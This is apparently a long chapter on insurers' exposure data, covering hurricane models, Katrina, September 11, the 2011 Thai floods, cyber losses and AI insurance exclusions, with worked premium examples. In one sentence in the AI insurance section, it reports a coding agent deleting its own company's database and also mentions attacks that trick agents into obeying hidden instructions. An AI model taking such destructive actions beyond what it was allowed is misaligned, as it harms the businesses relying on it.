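*Senate Bill 1964* (Silver, 2000) proposed barring insurers from using any model in a rate request until the commission had found a publicly owned one reliable. The current law contains no such ban, but Florida did get a public model, run by a centre at Florida International University. The Florida Legislature's *Fla. Stat. 627.06281* requires home insurers to hand over loss data and the matching exposure data within 30 days of a written request. The data include each property's location, age and wind protection, along with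 any damage the insurer paid for, all of which are needed to work out how well different kinds of house withstand a storm.

### What Hurricane Katrina showed in 2005

Hours after Hurricane Katrina hit the Gulf Coast in August 2005, the three main modelling firms gave estimates of insured losses ranging from $9 billion to $26.5 billion. In October, ISO's *Preliminary Estimate Puts Insured Losses from Hurricane Katrina at $34.4 Billion* (2005) put the loss well above that range, and Lewis later put it at more than $40 billion.

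Part of the error came from the models themselves. When the modelling firms made their first estimates, the levees protecting New Orleans seemed to have held, but they then broke and flooded most of the city. Risk Management Solutions (RMS), one of AIR's competitors, had simulated 100,000 years of hurricanes. According to Lewis, the levees had not failed in any simulated hurricane that passed as far from New Orleans as Katrina did.

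According to Verisk, which now owns AIR, hotels with little damage also made large claims for lost business because the whole region had shut down. AIR's program had not predicted these claims, and its staff had to call hotels to find out what had happened.

The other part came from exposure data. AIR Worldwide compared the property values recorded by insurers with more than half of the US property market against its construction specialists' estimates of rebuilding costs. The recorded values were significantly too low for nine out of ten commercial properties. Insurers' average values ranged from 20 to 80 percent of the specialists' estimates, so the 70 percent in the worked example is toward the high end. At 20 percent, a true loss of $5 billion would appear as $1 billion.

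AIR Worldwide (2007) found that more than half of the companies also lacked the building's construction type or use for over a third of their policies. It warned insurers not to enter a policy's coverage limit as the building's value. The limit is the most the insurer can pay, but most storm damage is partial. If a building worth $10 million has a policy limit of $4 million, 20 percent damage costs $2 million to repair, but a program that uses the limit as the value will estimate only $800,000.

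Insurers also made stranger mistakes, such as miscoding the riverboat casinos in Biloxi, Mississippi. If a model's input lists a moored boat as a building on land, its damage estimate will probably be badly wrong, however well it simulates the storm.

AIR and RMS both blamed insurers' data, which they had an obvious interest in doing, since the alternative was to blame their own products. But the missing fields and low values were real, and Clark has continued to complain about them since leaving AIR. She also accepts that data were only part of the problem, saying in Carrier Management (2015) that failing to enter the floating casinos and similar properties did not explain every miss.

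After thirteen years of pressure since Andrew, insurers could increasingly show where a building was, but many still did not know what it would cost to rebuild. Florida's reporting law could not have fixed this, because it covered only homes in Florida.

The problem persists. In Insurance Journal's *The Ghost of Hurricane Katrina Haunts Catastrophe Modelers* (2025), Clark calls the quality of commercial property data astonishingly poor. One reason she gives is that higher recorded values raise the estimated losses, and probably the premiums too. A business that wants cheap insurance and an insurer that wants to keep its customer can therefore both be happy with an old, low value.

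### Whether models breed false confidence

After Katrina, critics complained about bad data and also warned that insurers may rely on models' exact-looking numbers far more than anyone can justify. Insurance Journal (2005) called total reliance on models a recipe for disaster, but described them as useful as one part of an insurer's judgment.

A catastrophe model's main result, the distribution of hurricane losses, is very hard to check. Clark admitted in 1986 that there are no actual data to compare it with, because it describes an average over thousands of years for the property that exists now. Modellers can check whether the simulated storms resemble real ones and, with enough claims data, can also check the damage functions. A model that passes both tests may still be wrong about the rare storms that matter most.

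In 2007 Lewis reported different firms' estimates of what insurers would lose if the hurricane that hit Miami in 1926 struck again: $63 billion, $80 billion and $106 billion. They differed this much even though the storm's path was known. Estimates of how often such storms happen are even less certain. Just before Katrina, RMS expected a loss of that size once every 40 years. Seven months later it expected one every 20 years, after a panel of scientists concluded that warm seas were making hurricanes stronger and more frequent.

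Rating agencies relied on the modelling firms, and Lewis says the agencies demanded $82 billion of new capital from insurers after RMS revised its estimate. RMS may well have been right to revise it, but so many companies depended on a few models that a mistake in one could have spread through the whole industry.

Clark herself thinks insurers now overuse models. In Insurance & Technology she objects to pricing individual commercial policies from their modelled average loss, which can be uncertain by several hundred percent. A building that looked like a good risk may look like a bad one after a modelling firm updates its program, even though the building hasn't changed. She also criticises traditional models because their users cannot examine the assumptions. Her present company sells a more open kind, so this criticism is partly marketing, but Florida's legislators had much the same worry.

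Modellers reply that critics expect the wrong thing from models. Churney and Ma concede that every model is imperfect, but say that simulation gives a full picture of possible losses, which a loss history or a few chosen scenarios cannot give. A single hurricane does not show whether a model's long-run averages are right, whether its losses came as a surprise or were estimated well, as Andrew's were.

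They can also point out that only three very small Florida companies became insolvent after the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005, none of them because of Katrina. This is decent evidence that insurers were better prepared than in 1992. But by then insurers had also raised their prices and deductibles and could buy cover from new reinsurers, and nobody has separated the effect of the models from the effects of these other changes.

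A more modest defence is that models can rank risks even when their dollar figures are wrong. In Insurance Journal's *Lessons learned from 2005’s Katrina and 2006’s calm hurricane season* (2007), AIR's LaLonde says that if companies enter correct data, the models estimate relative risk, though not always the absolute level. Stipp compares this to a photograph of a man beside a giraffe, which shows which is taller but not how tall either is.

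That defence is fair for a model that underestimates all damage by the same proportion, but not for the exposure data that AIR found after Katrina. If two insurers cover identical buildings, and one records them at 80 percent of their value and the other at 20 percent, the second will appear to have a quarter of the first one's risk. A reinsurer that trusts the ranking will then offer the second insurer a lower price, even though its records are worse.

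## September 11 and the 2011 Thai floods: losses concentrated where no record showed it

After Hurricane Andrew, insurers improved their records of individual buildings, but those records left out the connections that caused large losses in two later disasters. On September 11, 2001, the attack on one site in New York led to claims under almost every kind of insurance, including some that had never had a catastrophe. In 2011, floods in Thailand stopped factories, and companies on other continents that relied on those factories for supplies lost part of their income.

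### Claims from one site

About 50,000 people worked at the World Trade Center, for 430 businesses, according to Insurance Journal. When hijackers flew two airliners into its towers, the leaseholder lost the buildings, tenants lost their offices and income, airlines faced lawsuits, and insurers owed benefits to the families of the dead. In 2002 the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, estimated that all of the day's attacks, including the one on the Pentagon, would cost insurers $40.2 billion. Canadian Underwriter reported how the total divided:

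| Kind of insurance | Estimated loss | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Business interruption | $11 billion | 27% |
| Liability, except aviation | $10 billion | 25% |
| Property other than the Twin Towers | $6 billion | 15% |
| The Twin Towers | $3.5 billion | 9% |
| Aviation liability | $3.5 billion | 9% |
| Life | $2.7 billion | 7% |
| Workers' compensation | $2 billion | 5% |
| Cancelled events | $1 billion | 2% |
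| Other | $0.5 billion | 1% |

Business interruption insurance pays for the income a company loses while it cannot operate. After September 11, these claims cost insurers more than all the damaged buildings and vehicles together, which made up less than a quarter of the total insured loss. An insurer that had carefully added up its property values in lower Manhattan would still have missed most of the loss.

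The liability figure was the least certain. *September 11, 2001* (Hartwig, 2021), a repost of a paper Hartwig wrote in August 2002 as chief economist of the Insurance Information Institute, cites a range of $5 billion to $20 billion. The Institute later put the total loss at only about $32.5 billion. The estimate probably fell partly because Congress capped the airlines' liability and set up a fund that paid $7 billion to victims and their families.

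The towers, by contrast, cost more than the table suggests. According to *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11*, a retrospective by the actuary Lynch, the leaseholder had $3.55 billion of cover from 22 insurers, but the parties had not agreed on the final wording. Two drafts were circulating, and only one specifically defined "occurrence". If the two crashes counted as two occurrences, the limit doubled. After six years of lawsuits, the insurers paid $4.55 billion. Although they knew what the towers were worth, they had no agreed record of what they had promised to pay. New York's regulator responded in 2008 by calling for final policies within 90 days.

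Insurers survived September 11 much better than they had survived Hurricane Andrew. By July 2002, no insurer selling directly to the public had failed, and only one reinsurer had. At least 119 companies shared the loss, and reinsurers bore about two-thirds of it.

### The missing headcount

Workers' compensation pays for medical care and lost wages after a workplace injury, and supports the families of workers who die. Insurance Journal reported about 2,200 death claims from the World Trade Center by April 2002, as many as New York State normally had in four or five years. Cost estimates ranged from $1.3 billion, the low end of the estimate in PropertyCasualty360's *Terrorism Leaves WC Insurers Exposed* (2002), to more than $3.5 billion in Insurance Journal.

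Until then, 25 deaths had been the industry's worst case, according to slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2002). A rough calculation shows how far off that was. New York paid a surviving spouse $400 a week for life or until remarriage. If every victim left a spouse who drew this for 40 years, and leaving out interest, the cost would be

25 deaths × $400 × 52 weeks × 40 years = $20.8 million.

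For an employer with 1,000 people in one building, the same calculation gives $832 million. One employer's policy described in the slides actually cost its insurer more than $250 million.

Only an insurer that knew how many people worked in the building could have done the second calculation. Workers' compensation premiums depend mainly on payroll, which doesn't show how many employees work at the same address.

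The evidence that insurers could not count their insured workers in the towers is indirect, because no insurer seems to have admitted it publicly. In *Insurance and September 11* (Liedtke and Courbage, eds., 2002), William Bailey recalls an early fear of 25,000 deaths, based on estimates of how many people were usually in the towers. A year later, the actuaries' slides still gave round estimates of staff numbers, such as 1,900 for the insurance broker Marsh and 3,000 for the Port Authority. Insurance Journal's *Workers' Comp Market Addresses Catastrophe Risks Following Sept. 11* (2002) reports that insurers were only then collecting more detailed workers' compensation data and linking them to their records for other kinds of insurance.

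The linking mattered because one insurer might cover a tenant's furniture, income and employees under three policies that different departments managed. To check its accumulation, the insurer picks an address, draws a circle around it and lists all types of policies inside. It then assumes an event, such as a truck bomb, and adds up the claims. Suppose an insurer finds $150 million of property and 900 insured workers in the circle. If the bomb destroys half the property and kills 30 percent of the workers, the insurer owes $75 million for property and, at $800,000 per death, $216 million for the workers. Its property department, working alone, would have found only about a quarter of the loss.

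A.M. Best, an agency that rates insurers, began developing a test of this kind in 2002. Many insurers were also reducing the cover they sold to employers with more than 50 workers in one place, according to Hartwig.

### Exclusions and the first terrorism models

RAND explains that before September 11, American commercial policies generally did not mention terrorism, so they covered it under their general terms. Insurance for a kind of loss that a policy neither includes nor excludes is called silent cover. Insurers charged little or nothing for it, even though the 1993 terrorist bombing of the World Trade Center had cost them $510 million.

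Reinsurers began excluding terrorism as their contracts came up for renewal, and insurers asked state regulators for permission to do the same. By August 2002, 45 states had agreed. The five that had not, including New York and California, accounted for about 36 percent of commercial premiums. No state allowed the exclusion in workers' compensation, the line in which insurers knew least about their accumulations of risk.

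In September 2002 the modelling firm RMS released a terrorism model (Business Insurance, 2002). It had nothing like the weather records behind hurricane models, so its users had to rely on judgements of what terrorists intend. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that insurers had made great progress in measuring accumulations but had limited confidence in the models, according to GlobeSt (2006). This is unsurprising, because insurers can measure an accumulation from facts about their own customers but must largely guess the chance of an attack.

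Data about customers was also incomplete. In 2014, a presidential working group quoted in U.S. *Senate Report 113-199* still listed insufficient exposure data among the obstacles to better terrorism models.

### The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act and its late data

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002 as a three-year measure. It requires insurers to offer terrorism cover in most kinds of commercial insurance, and in return the government pays part of the claims after a large attack. Congress has extended it four times, most recently to the end of 2027. On December 8, 2026, the House passed a Senate bill that would extend it to 2034, and the bill now awaits the president's signature (Hemenway, 2026, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*).

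Under the current terms, the government shares insured losses from a terrorist attack only if the Treasury certifies the attack and the losses pass $200 million, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the eligible lines. The government then pays 80 percent of the rest, until total losses reach $100 billion in a year.

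Under these terms, the cost to the government depends on who insured the buildings as well as on the size of the loss. Eligible premiums were $327 billion in 2025, so all the deductibles together come to about $65 billion. If a $10 billion attack hit every insurer in proportion to its premiums, none would exceed its deductible and the government would pay nothing. If the same loss fell equally on five insurers with deductibles of $500 million each, the government would owe

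5 × 0.8 × ($2 billion − $0.5 billion) = $6 billion.

To tell these cases apart in advance, the Treasury needed to know which insurers had accumulated cover in which places. The original Act required it to compile insurers' premium rates every year, but GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* (2014) found that it had not done so. It had relied mainly on insurance brokers and voluntary comments from companies. Treasury officials replied that this was enough for their required reports, and that the cost of an attack would depend on circumstances nobody could know beforehand, but they accepted that hypothetical examples might help.

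A 2015 law required the Treasury to collect data from insurers each year, including the location of what they covered. Answering was voluntary for the first request, in March 2016 (Insurance Journal, 2016), and became compulsory in 2017. The government had carried the risk for more than 13 years before it systematically asked insurers for data, and for more than 14 before they had to provide it.

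By the time of GAO's audit, no attack had triggered the programme, so the delay had done no visible harm. But Congress had renewed the programme twice without good estimates of what it might cost. The Treasury could run it for years without the data because the programme charges nothing in advance and recovers money through surcharges after an attack. Florida's hurricane fund, by contrast, could not bill insurers without knowing the value of the property they covered.

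The Treasury now also describes a hypothetical attack each year and asks insurers to estimate what they would lose. The 2025 attack was set in Newark, New Jersey, and the 2026 one in Ashburn, Virginia. For Ashburn, insurers had to estimate property, workers' compensation and cyber losses from the same event. Few insurers could have made that kind of check across departments in 2001.

### How Thai factories stopped companies abroad

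Ordinary business interruption insurance applies when a company's own premises suffer damage. Contingent business interruption insurance covers income a company loses because of damage to someone else's property, typically a supplier's or a customer's (Law Journal Newsletters, 2012). *A previously unimaginable risk potential* had already discussed such claims after September 11.

In 2011, floods covered several industrial estates in Thailand where foreign manufacturers had clustered. Thailand made about a quarter of the world's hard drive components, according to the reinsurer Munich Re, quoted by ProgramBusiness. One drive maker, Western Digital, estimated its flood costs at $225 million to $275 million. The British company Pace, which made television decoders, had no flooded factory but bought its drives mainly from Western Digital. Insurance Journal's *Insurers Bracing for Thai Flood Claims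 at More Than $10B* (2011) reported that Pace warned investors its profits would suffer.

Hard drive prices more than doubled. The floods also reached factories belonging to Sony, Nikon, Canon, Honda, Nissan and Toyota. A Lloyd's of London review, quoted by Insurance Journal (2012), says that some Japanese firms had moved production to Thailand partly to avoid disasters at home. The firms had spread their factories across countries, but many had chosen the same few industrial estates. The floods cost Japan's three big property insurers more than the great earthquake of March 2011.

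The total insured loss was over $15 billion, according to the lawyers Johnston, Wongkaweepairot and colleagues. Nobody seems to have established how much of it came from contingent claims. Insurers took a long time to work out the full loss. Asia Insurance Review blames the delay on the length of the floods, the complexity of the interruption claims and a general lack of data on what insurers covered in Thailand.

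### Why insurers had no list of suppliers

The way insurers sold contingent cover explains much of this. Some policies apply only to suppliers at named locations, so the insurer has a list from the start. Others are "blanket" policies, which an insurer can sell without learning where any of the suppliers are. Reed Smith's *Coverage for the Thailand Floods Learning Lessons* (2011), a law firm's guide for policyholders, describes blanket policies as varying widely. Some cover any direct supplier, and others cover suppliers "of any tier", meaning the suppliers' own suppliers as well.

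Suppose an insurer has 40 customers in Europe and North America, none of which owns anything in Thailand. Each has $10 million of blanket cover, and all of them buy parts from the same two factories on one Thai industrial estate. The insurer's map of its customers would show nothing in Thailand, but one flood there could cost it $400 million.

Asking the customers would have solved part of the problem. Pace knew that it bought from Western Digital, but a broadcaster waiting for Pace's decoders might not have known that the drives inside them came from Thailand. Asia Insurance Review says that insurers still lacked essential supplier data after the floods, because companies either would not cooperate or could not obtain the information themselves.

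The responses mostly concerned contracts, prices and capital. Munich Re said it would take more account of whether a customer had alternative suppliers when it priced contingent cover. The law firm HFW, in *Nat cat reminder to market*, thought insurers might lower their limits or restrict cover to known categories of supplier. Thailand's regulator raised the minimum capital ratio for insurers from 125 to 140 percent in January 2013. The floods do not appear to have led to a common standard for recording suppliers in the way that Hurricane Andrew led to ZIP-code reporting.

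Restricting cover to named suppliers improves the data, because customers must name their suppliers to get the cover. But customers then bear any loss from a supplier they did not know about, which may be the one they most needed to insure. When Thailand flooded severely again in 2025, Johnston and colleagues were still advising insurers to review their contingent cover and prepare for disputes over uninsured losses.

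### Whether anyone can collect data for an unimagined disaster

Insurers can object that this looks easy only in hindsight. Liedtke and Courbage write that no insurance scenario had included the September 11 attacks. Jimi Grande, a lobbyist for an association of American insurers, made a similar point to Hemenway about future attacks: "We can't insure what we can't know or predict."

This argument is good for frequency but much weaker for the size of the loss. No record available in 2001 would have given an insurer the annual chance that hijackers would fly airliners into the towers, and without that chance it could not calculate a fair price. But it could have asked what it would owe if the towers were destroyed and everyone in them killed, since the risk of an earthquake or an ordinary fire already gave it enough reason to.

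RMS had been analysing workers' compensation risk since 1994. In April 2002, Insurance Journal reported RMS's advice to record each workplace's address, construction and number of employees to model earthquakes. RMS added that the same data would put an upper limit on losses from unforeseen events such as terrorist attacks.

The Thai floods offer a similar test of how well property values indicate losses. The regulator valued all insured property on the flooded estates at $20 billion, according to ProgramBusiness' *Swiss Re Estimates Claims Costs from Thailand Flood at 600m*. The reinsurer Swiss Re at first expected a loss to the whole market of $8 billion to $11 billion, well below the eventual $15 billion or more. The property's value was not enough to predict the loss, but it showed that the loss could be much larger than the early estimates.

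Four kinds of fact would have helped whatever the cause:

| Fact | Use on September 11 | Use in the Thai floods | Did insurers have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Finding every policy at one site | Finding insured factories on the same estate | Often for property, but not linked across policies; poor in Thailand |
| Value | Limiting the possible property claim | Limiting the possible damage on the estates | Yes for the towers; incomplete in Thailand |
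| Headcount | Estimating death and injury claims | Little | Apparently often missing |
| Dependence on suppliers | Finding businesses that would lose income after damage elsewhere | Finding foreign customers that would have to stop work | Mostly missing under blanket policies |

An airline's insurer could not have found its $3.5 billion of liability by looking up addresses, because its policy had no connection with the towers until the planes hit them. Insurers also cannot record everything about every customer, so they need some idea of how losses happen to choose what to record.

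The insurers of 2011 knew that a supplier's stoppage could cause losses, because they were selling insurance against it. They needed to know which businesses depended on which suppliers, and they could have asked about direct suppliers, at least, on the application form. They did not need to foresee whether the cause would be a fire, a flood or, as might happen now, the failure of an AI model that many businesses share.

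## Cyber insurance and AI insurance: excluding losses that cannot be counted

Cyber insurers cover damage from hackers and faulty software, and they face the same problem with shared suppliers that the Thai floods exposed. One virus can reach thousands of businesses that have nothing in common except a program they all use. After an expensive attack in 2017, insurers clarified what their policies covered, but they were slow to share records of their losses. Many are now moving to exclude AI losses before any AI disaster has happened and with little data on losses or exposure.

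### NotPetya and silent cyber cover

In June 2017 a computer virus called NotPetya spread from the updates of a Ukrainian tax program to companies around the world. It made the files on infected computers permanently unreadable. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion. Industry estimates put the insurers' share at roughly $3 billion, most of it under property and other policies that insurers had not priced for a cyber attack.

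This was silent cover, like the terrorism cover in American policies before September 11. Most of the claims went to the departments that insured buildings and machinery.

The best-known dispute involved the American drug maker Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded hostile or warlike acts, and the US and British governments had blamed Russia's military for the attack. The New Jersey courts sided with Merck, most recently on appeal in 2023. According to CSIS, the two sides settled in January 2024, the day before the state's supreme court was to hear the case. That was more than six years after the attack, and the supreme court never ruled on what the exclusion meant.

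Lloyd's of London dealt with the unclear wording by requiring its underwriters to make clear in every policy whether it covered cyber losses, starting with property damage policies that began on or after January 1, 2020 (Lloyd's, 2019). Underwriters had to change any policy that neither excluded cyber losses nor expressly covered them. Lloyd's phased in the requirement in four stages, the last of which ended in July 2021 (Lloyd's, 2022).

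The order produced basic exposure data, since an insurer could now list the policies that would pay after a cyber attack. Insurers still did not know how often attacks would happen or what they would cost.

### A shared repository that never opened

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began working on that shortage of loss data before NotPetya. According to GCN's *DHS preps Cyber Incident Data Repository* (2017), the idea for the repository grew out of conversations in 2012 about using insurance to improve security. DHS hoped that insurers would charge well-protected companies less, but insurers had no data showing how far protection reduced losses.

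DHS's *The Value Proposition for a Cyber Incident Data Repository* (2015) proposed a trusted repository where companies and insurers would anonymously share details of cyber incidents. A working group of insurers and corporate security chiefs then discussed which categories of data to collect. DHS illustrated the categories with sample cases, including a near miss, an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. Another DHS paper dealt entirely with the obstacles that might stop companies from sharing.

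In April 2017, Nextgov's *The Government Wants a Thriving Cyber Insurance Market* reported that the team was building a demonstration version full of invented incidents, which it planned to show companies to convince them that their real data would be safe. The project had apparently gone no further by December 2020. At that point CISA's *Cybersecurity Insurance*, a web page from the DHS agency responsible for cybersecurity, still listed as open questions whether existing repositories were good enough and whether anyone should build a new one.

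Even a working repository might have come too late to help insurers set prices. Insurers told DHS that they would need 10 to 15 years of data before the data made a difference to the market. But in 2020 and 2021 a surge of ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, sharply raised cyber premiums. A repository opened in 2017 would have held only a few years of data by then, much of it about other kinds of attack.

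### Why rivals withhold loss data

Insurers had their own reasons for not sharing data, and an example shows two of them. Suppose one large insurer has 500 cyber claims and ten small insurers have 50 each. If the claims are independent, a count of n claims varies by about √n through chance, so an estimated claim rate is typically off by a fraction of about 1/√n.

| | Claims it has alone | Typical error | Claims in a full pool | Typical error |
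|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large insurer | 500 | 4.5% | 1,000 | 3.2% |
| Each small insurer | 50 | 14% | 1,000 | 3.2% |

Everyone's estimates improve, but the large insurer gains little and gives up its whole advantage over competitors. Trout and colleagues say this advantage is typically valuable in new kinds of insurance, because the first insurers to gather data can sell cover that nobody else knows how to price.

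A small insurer does best if it can read the pool without contributing. If it withheld its 50 claims, it would still have all 1,000 to work with, and the other ten insurers would barely notice that they had only 950. If every insurer did this, there would be no pool. Admitting only contributors solves this problem, but it does not give the large insurer a better reason to join.

Companies that suffer attacks worry instead that a written account of their mistakes could help someone sue them. Insurers may share this worry, since they often pay for the lawsuits. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped clients hide damaging information for this reason.

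Removing a company's name protects it less than it seems to, especially when the loss is large. A file about an unnamed drug maker that lost $1.4 billion in June 2017 is obviously about Merck. Removing the industry, date and amount as well would protect the company, but an actuary could then do very little with the file.

American competition law is not the main obstacle to pooling claims data. Trout and colleagues point out that the McCarran-Ferguson Act lets US insurers do this despite antitrust rules. In 2021, more than 20 years after the first cyber policies, several large cyber insurers formed CyberAcuView, a partnership that combines their data and gives the analysis to its members.

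Pooling has worked well in at least one other field. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists and insurers began to study confidential malpractice claims and recommend safer practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for doctors who adopted them. The anesthesia death rate fell from about one patient in 10,000 in the 1970s to a tenth of that by the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues report that the project is widely credited with much of the decline.

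The anaesthetists had some advantages over the cyber insurers. Their project used closed claims, so participants had less to fear from lawsuits, and it involved a professional body that did not compete with the insurers. The causes of death under anaesthesia also changed more slowly than hackers' methods, which made old claims more useful.

### CrowdStrike and the federal reporting rule

Governments can also make companies report. In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which will require companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. The requirement starts only when CISA issues a final rule. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline and moved the target to May 2026, so at the end of 2025 companies still did not have to report under the law. The reports will go to CISA, and insurers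 will have to rely on whatever the agency publishes.

On July 19, 2024, a major loss occurred without an attacker when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. Trout and colleagues cite estimates of tens of billions of dollars in US losses.

Insurers escaped most of the cost of the CrowdStrike outage, partly because many cyber policies pay for lost income only after a waiting period of several hours. Early estimates of the insured loss ranged from about $400 million to $1.5 billion. If the computers had taken a week to repair, the waiting period would have made little difference, and an insurer would have needed to know how many of its clients used CrowdStrike.

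### The exclusion of AI losses in 2025 and 2026

Insurers have usually added exclusions after large losses. *Artificial Insurance* (Kenneally, 2025) lists exclusions for asbestos and pollution in the late 1980s, for terrorism after September 11, and for viruses after the 2002 SARS outbreak. Insurers are adding AI exclusions before any loss of that size. They have some reason for alarm, since US consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits against businesses in 2025, up 140 percent from 2024.

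Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from coverage. The wording comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts policy forms that many of them use. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such filings by April, according to the news site The Information. In July, ISO's parent company, Verisk, confirmed that it was working on further exclusions for AI agents.

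Some AI exclusions are very broad. One filed by the insurer W. R. Berkley applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS objects that a company could lose its cover because someone suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. The objection seems fair, since liability insurance exists partly to pay for defending against claims that turn out to be wrong.

Insurers that win approval to exclude AI may not use it, so an approval rate of 80 percent does not mean that 80 percent of policies exclude AI. The insurer AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to use it. Each state regulator sees only the filings in its own state, and according to CSIS, nobody has compiled a national picture of what businesses can still insure.

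For now, most AI cover appears to be silent. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover in March 2026. The figure deserves some caution because lead author Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells explicit AI cover. Nobody can measure the share precisely while insurers do not ask which clients use agents.

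Silent cover may also pay less than clients expect. Kenneally compared seven common types of policy with 15 kinds of AI risk and judged that cyber insurance covered them best. But cyber policies generally require a security failure. If a company's own coding agent deletes its database, as Replit's did, there may be no intruder and so no valid claim. Kenneally's analysis is an expert judgement of typical policies, and a court could interpret a particular policy differently.

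*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers had taken a visible position on 461 of the 1,430 possible combinations. Of those 461, 52.7 percent were expressly covered, 27.5 percent were silent and 19.7 percent were excluded.

These shares measure something different from the estimate that 90 percent of exposure is silent, although they look much better for clients. Fourteen of the 26 products were policies or extensions designed for AI, and the study gave a small specialist policy the same weight as a type of insurance that thousands of companies buy. It also relied on public descriptions, including marketing, so its authors treat the covered share as an upper limit.

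### What the specialist insurers offer

The reinsurer Munich Re has sold aiSure, the oldest of the specialist products, since 2018. The insurer and client agree on a performance target for a particular AI system, such as an error rate, and the policy pays if the system does worse. Other products are closer to ordinary liability insurance. Armilla covers AI errors up to $25 million per client, and AIUC covers AI agents up to $50 million. Testudo began selling cover for lawsuits over generative AI in January 2026.

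These limits would be enough for many businesses but not for the largest. They are also tiny compared with what the leading AI companies may owe. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover in October 2025, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement.

Some products don't cover the most common way of using AI. AXA XL's October 2024 extension covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. CSIS explains that an insurer can check how a client built and tested its own model much more easily than it can check a model the client rents.

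AI insurance has many potential customers. For *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report from the insurers' think tank the Geneva Association, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) surveyed 600 people who help choose their companies' insurance. More than 90 percent saw a need for AI cover, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it. Companies that used AI heavily or had already suffered serious AI failures were especially interested. An insurer that cannot tell these companies apart from safer ones will charge them all the same price and attract too many of the risky ones.

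Jia and colleagues also rated generative AI against nine standard criteria of insurability, though they describe the ratings as subjective. Generative AI scored worst on the largest possible loss, the average loss and the difference between what clients and insurers know. They were less worried about how often losses happen, because they expected enough losses in the medium term to estimate this. Insurers can make that estimate only if someone records the losses.

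So far the specialists seem to be keeping what they learn to themselves, much as cyber insurers did. None of the AI products in *The Insurability Frontier* has a published record of how its claims developed over time. Armilla and AIUC had been selling cover for less than two years, so they may not have much to publish. Munich Re has sold aiSure for much longer but does not publish its losses either.

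A companion study to *The Insurability Frontier* compared available insurance with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the world changes, but the study found no incidents of it. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent kind of recent incident. Insurers may prefer to cover drift because they can measure it and write it into a contract. But public incident lists are also likely to miss drift, because a model that gradually gets worse rarely makes the news.

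CSIS and Trout and colleagues both expect AI loss data to be easier to share than cyber data, because a report that a model invented a medical code does not help a hacker the way a report of an unrepaired security hole might. This holds for ordinary errors but not for attacks that trick agents into obeying hidden instructions. Companies can also be sued over ordinary errors, which gives them a reason not to share those reports either. Trout and colleagues add that AI changes so quickly that private data soon loses its value, but this also weakens the case for a pool, since shared data would go out of date just as fast.

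### What one shared model does to a thousand policies

The hardest losses to insure are those that reach many clients together. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay $1 million if the client's AI system fails, and each client has a 1 percent chance of a failure in any year. The average yearly loss is

1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = $10 million.

If the failures are independent, the number of claims has a standard deviation, a measure of its typical variation, of

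√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1.

The yearly loss therefore usually falls within about $3 million of the average. Now suppose all the clients use the same model, and the only possible failure affects all of them.

| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | about $3 million | about $100 million |
| Chance of paying nothing in a year | less than 0.01% | 99% |
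| Chance of losing more than $20 million | less than 0.2% | 1% |
| Largest loss with a real chance of happening | little more than $20 million | $1 billion |

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each covering a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss. It expects $10 million in claims a year whether failures are independent or shared, but it must also hold enough in reserve for a very bad year, and investors want a 10 percent return on that reserve. If failures are independent, it might hold $20 million and pay investors $2 million a year, so each policy would cost about $12,000 before expenses. If one failure could hit every policyholder at once, it would need $1 billion in reserve and pay investors $100 million a year, so each policy would cost about $110,000. Few businesses would pay that to insure against a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million.

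This exaggerates the difference somewhat, because an insurer can use the same reserves to back hurricane or fire policies that are unlikely to produce large claims in the same year. But *The Insurability Frontier* similarly concludes that clients would not pay a premium high enough to cover the worst shared failure. None of the 26 products it examined covers the combined losses of many insurers' clients.

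Real clients will have both kinds of failure, which makes the risk of a shared failure harder to see. If each client has a 0.5 percent chance each year of failing alone and the same chance of failing because the shared model fails, the insurer would receive about five claims in an ordinary year and might conclude that its average loss was $5 million. The true average is about $10 million, but 20 years of claims would have about a 90 percent chance of containing no shared failure.

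To estimate the worst case, the insurer needs to know which model each client uses. If the 1,000 clients were split evenly among five models, the failure of one model would cost the insurer at most $200 million. An insurer with this information could stop accepting clients that use a model once its exposure to that model reached a limit, as fire insurers did with city blocks. But it would have little choice, because three providers have most of the market.

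Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks what share of agents depends on the same three model providers, the same cloud companies or the same data sources. It would help if insurers asked their clients, but a business that buys software with AI inside may not know whose model it uses. Insurers also cannot easily find out for themselves. In a contribution to the report by Jia and colleagues, Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine notes that outsiders can often assess a company's cyber risk from public data, but its AI is mostly hidden inside the company.

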